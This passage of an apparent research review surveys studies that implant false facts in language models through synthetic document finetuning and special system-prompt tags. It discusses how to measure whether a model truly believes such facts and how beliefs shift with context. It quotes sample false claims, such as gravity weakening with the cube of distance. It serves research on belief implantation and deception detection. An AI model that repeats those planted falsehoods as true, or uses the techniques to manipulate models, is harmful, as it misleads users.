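Slocum and colleagues tested behavior more broadly, using 24 false facts implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, and they tested it in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses the false claim in tasks that don't ask about it. Besides giving the model practical tasks such as the smart oven, the researchers asked it about the claim's consequences (safety rules in a commercial bakery, for the claim about hot ovens) and asked it for rough estimates several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that some of its training was false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another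 model argue against the claim for four turns. To test internal representation, they used hidden-state classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three for most facts, but the results depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Classifiers couldn't tell any of these claims from true ones |
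| Earlier recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Three of five escaped the classifiers |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenge, but classifiers detected it |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way under scrutiny, and classifiers detected it |

The classifier results come from a stricter test, in which the researchers implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones in a smaller model. A detected fact isn't necessarily one the model disbelieves, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifiers may have picked up on that difference.

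Tests of use, internal representation and resistance to challenge can also give different results. The best of 20 persuasive system prompts made the untrained model use a false fact in related tasks about as readily as training did, and ordinary hidden-state classifiers labelled the fact true. But the model often abandoned the belief when challenged. A researcher who tested only use or only internal representation would have concluded that the prompt worked as well as training.

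Direct questions can also miss differences in how models use a false belief. One experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied their diversity. Greater diversity made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it made the model apply the fact much more often elsewhere.

Likelihoods did help predict one thing, which was how readily the model would adopt each false claim. Before any training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts in most of the later tests, and it was a better predictor than the model's own 1-to-10 ratings of each claim's plausibility. The figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it reflects how false the answers were after training, not how much they changed.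 Some of the plausible claims about recent events got high scores without training. This is still the best evidence that a likelihood can predict how a model will act on a planted falsehood, but it doesn't show that likelihoods can predict what a model will do once it has adopted one.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

A later study makes it harder to distinguish believing a fact from going along with it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, and tested the model on facts it had never seen.

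The main score, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model's score is low partly because of this definition. In a smaller test, that model acted on the false fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses.

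When answering questions about consequences or making rough estimates, the model used many unseen facts nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately. It was more likely than those models to abandon a fact when a user insisted twice that it was wrong. The researchers also translated the model's internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were about as rare as in a model with an implanted fact, and much rarer than in the original model. This is consistent with belief, but also with the model having learned not to assess what the tag contains.

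Further training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, and the belief rate rose again. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes. They add that behaviour alone can't distinguish belief from compliance. In early trials of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the tag did not clearly change behaviour more than the same text in an ordinary system prompt, despite the high belief rates.

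### Beliefs that change with the context

All these tests assume that a model has one belief for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they gave it dramatic roles from the MASK benchmark, such as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, it almost always stopped roleplaying when invited to. They infer that some prompts change what a model believes, while others only get it to play a role.

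*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement a model internally represents as false at the start of a conversation can be represented as true a few turns later, and the reverse. These changes mostly affect how the model represents information relevant to the conversation, while its representations of general information stay largely the same. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated beliefs from its actions, either of which can shift as the model reads or talks.

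A model's own reasoning can change the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. A model's answers after one passage also predicted its decisions after that passage better than its decisions after a different one.

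A margin computed after a short, neutral prompt describes the model in that context. For a planted belief about a capital city, the result may carry over well to conversations about other topics, and Slocum and colleagues found that most implanted facts survived four turns of argument. The margin is a weaker guide to how the model will treat the fact in a long conversation about it.

### Two readings of the gap

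One reading of these results is that no single probe measures belief. A model can complete a sentence with the false capital, reject it in a yes-or-no question and back down when challenged, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of these responses as what it really believes. Slocum and colleagues' use of many tests reflects this view. The other reading is that a likelihood probe is a sound measure of something narrower, namely whether training has made the false answer more probable relative to the true one after a given wording. Tian and Rizoiu's probe measured this correctly in all eight models and failed only to predict how the models would use the false belief.

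The second reading fits the evidence on likelihoods better. The game also used likelihoods, yet it detected changes that the direct probe missed, so the direct probe probably missed them because of its question rather than its use of likelihoods. A researcher who cares about a particular use of a belief can measure likelihoods in that use, for example by comparing the probabilities of 350 and 450 where a baking program sets the temperature. But if each probe covers only its own question, a reassuring result on one is little reason to trust the model elsewhere, and nobody can write a probe for every use.

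Smolin and Wilder's results are the main reason to hope that probes can predict more. In their best models, the probability stated in answer to one well-chosen question gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. It was a much poorer substitute for those responses in weaker models, and the models in the capital game were mostly small. Capable models might therefore use a planted falsehood more consistently than the game suggests. However, nobody had trained Smolin and Wilder's models towards a particular answer. Training on a falsehood affects some wordings much more directly than others, and this may be what makes a model's responses inconsistent.
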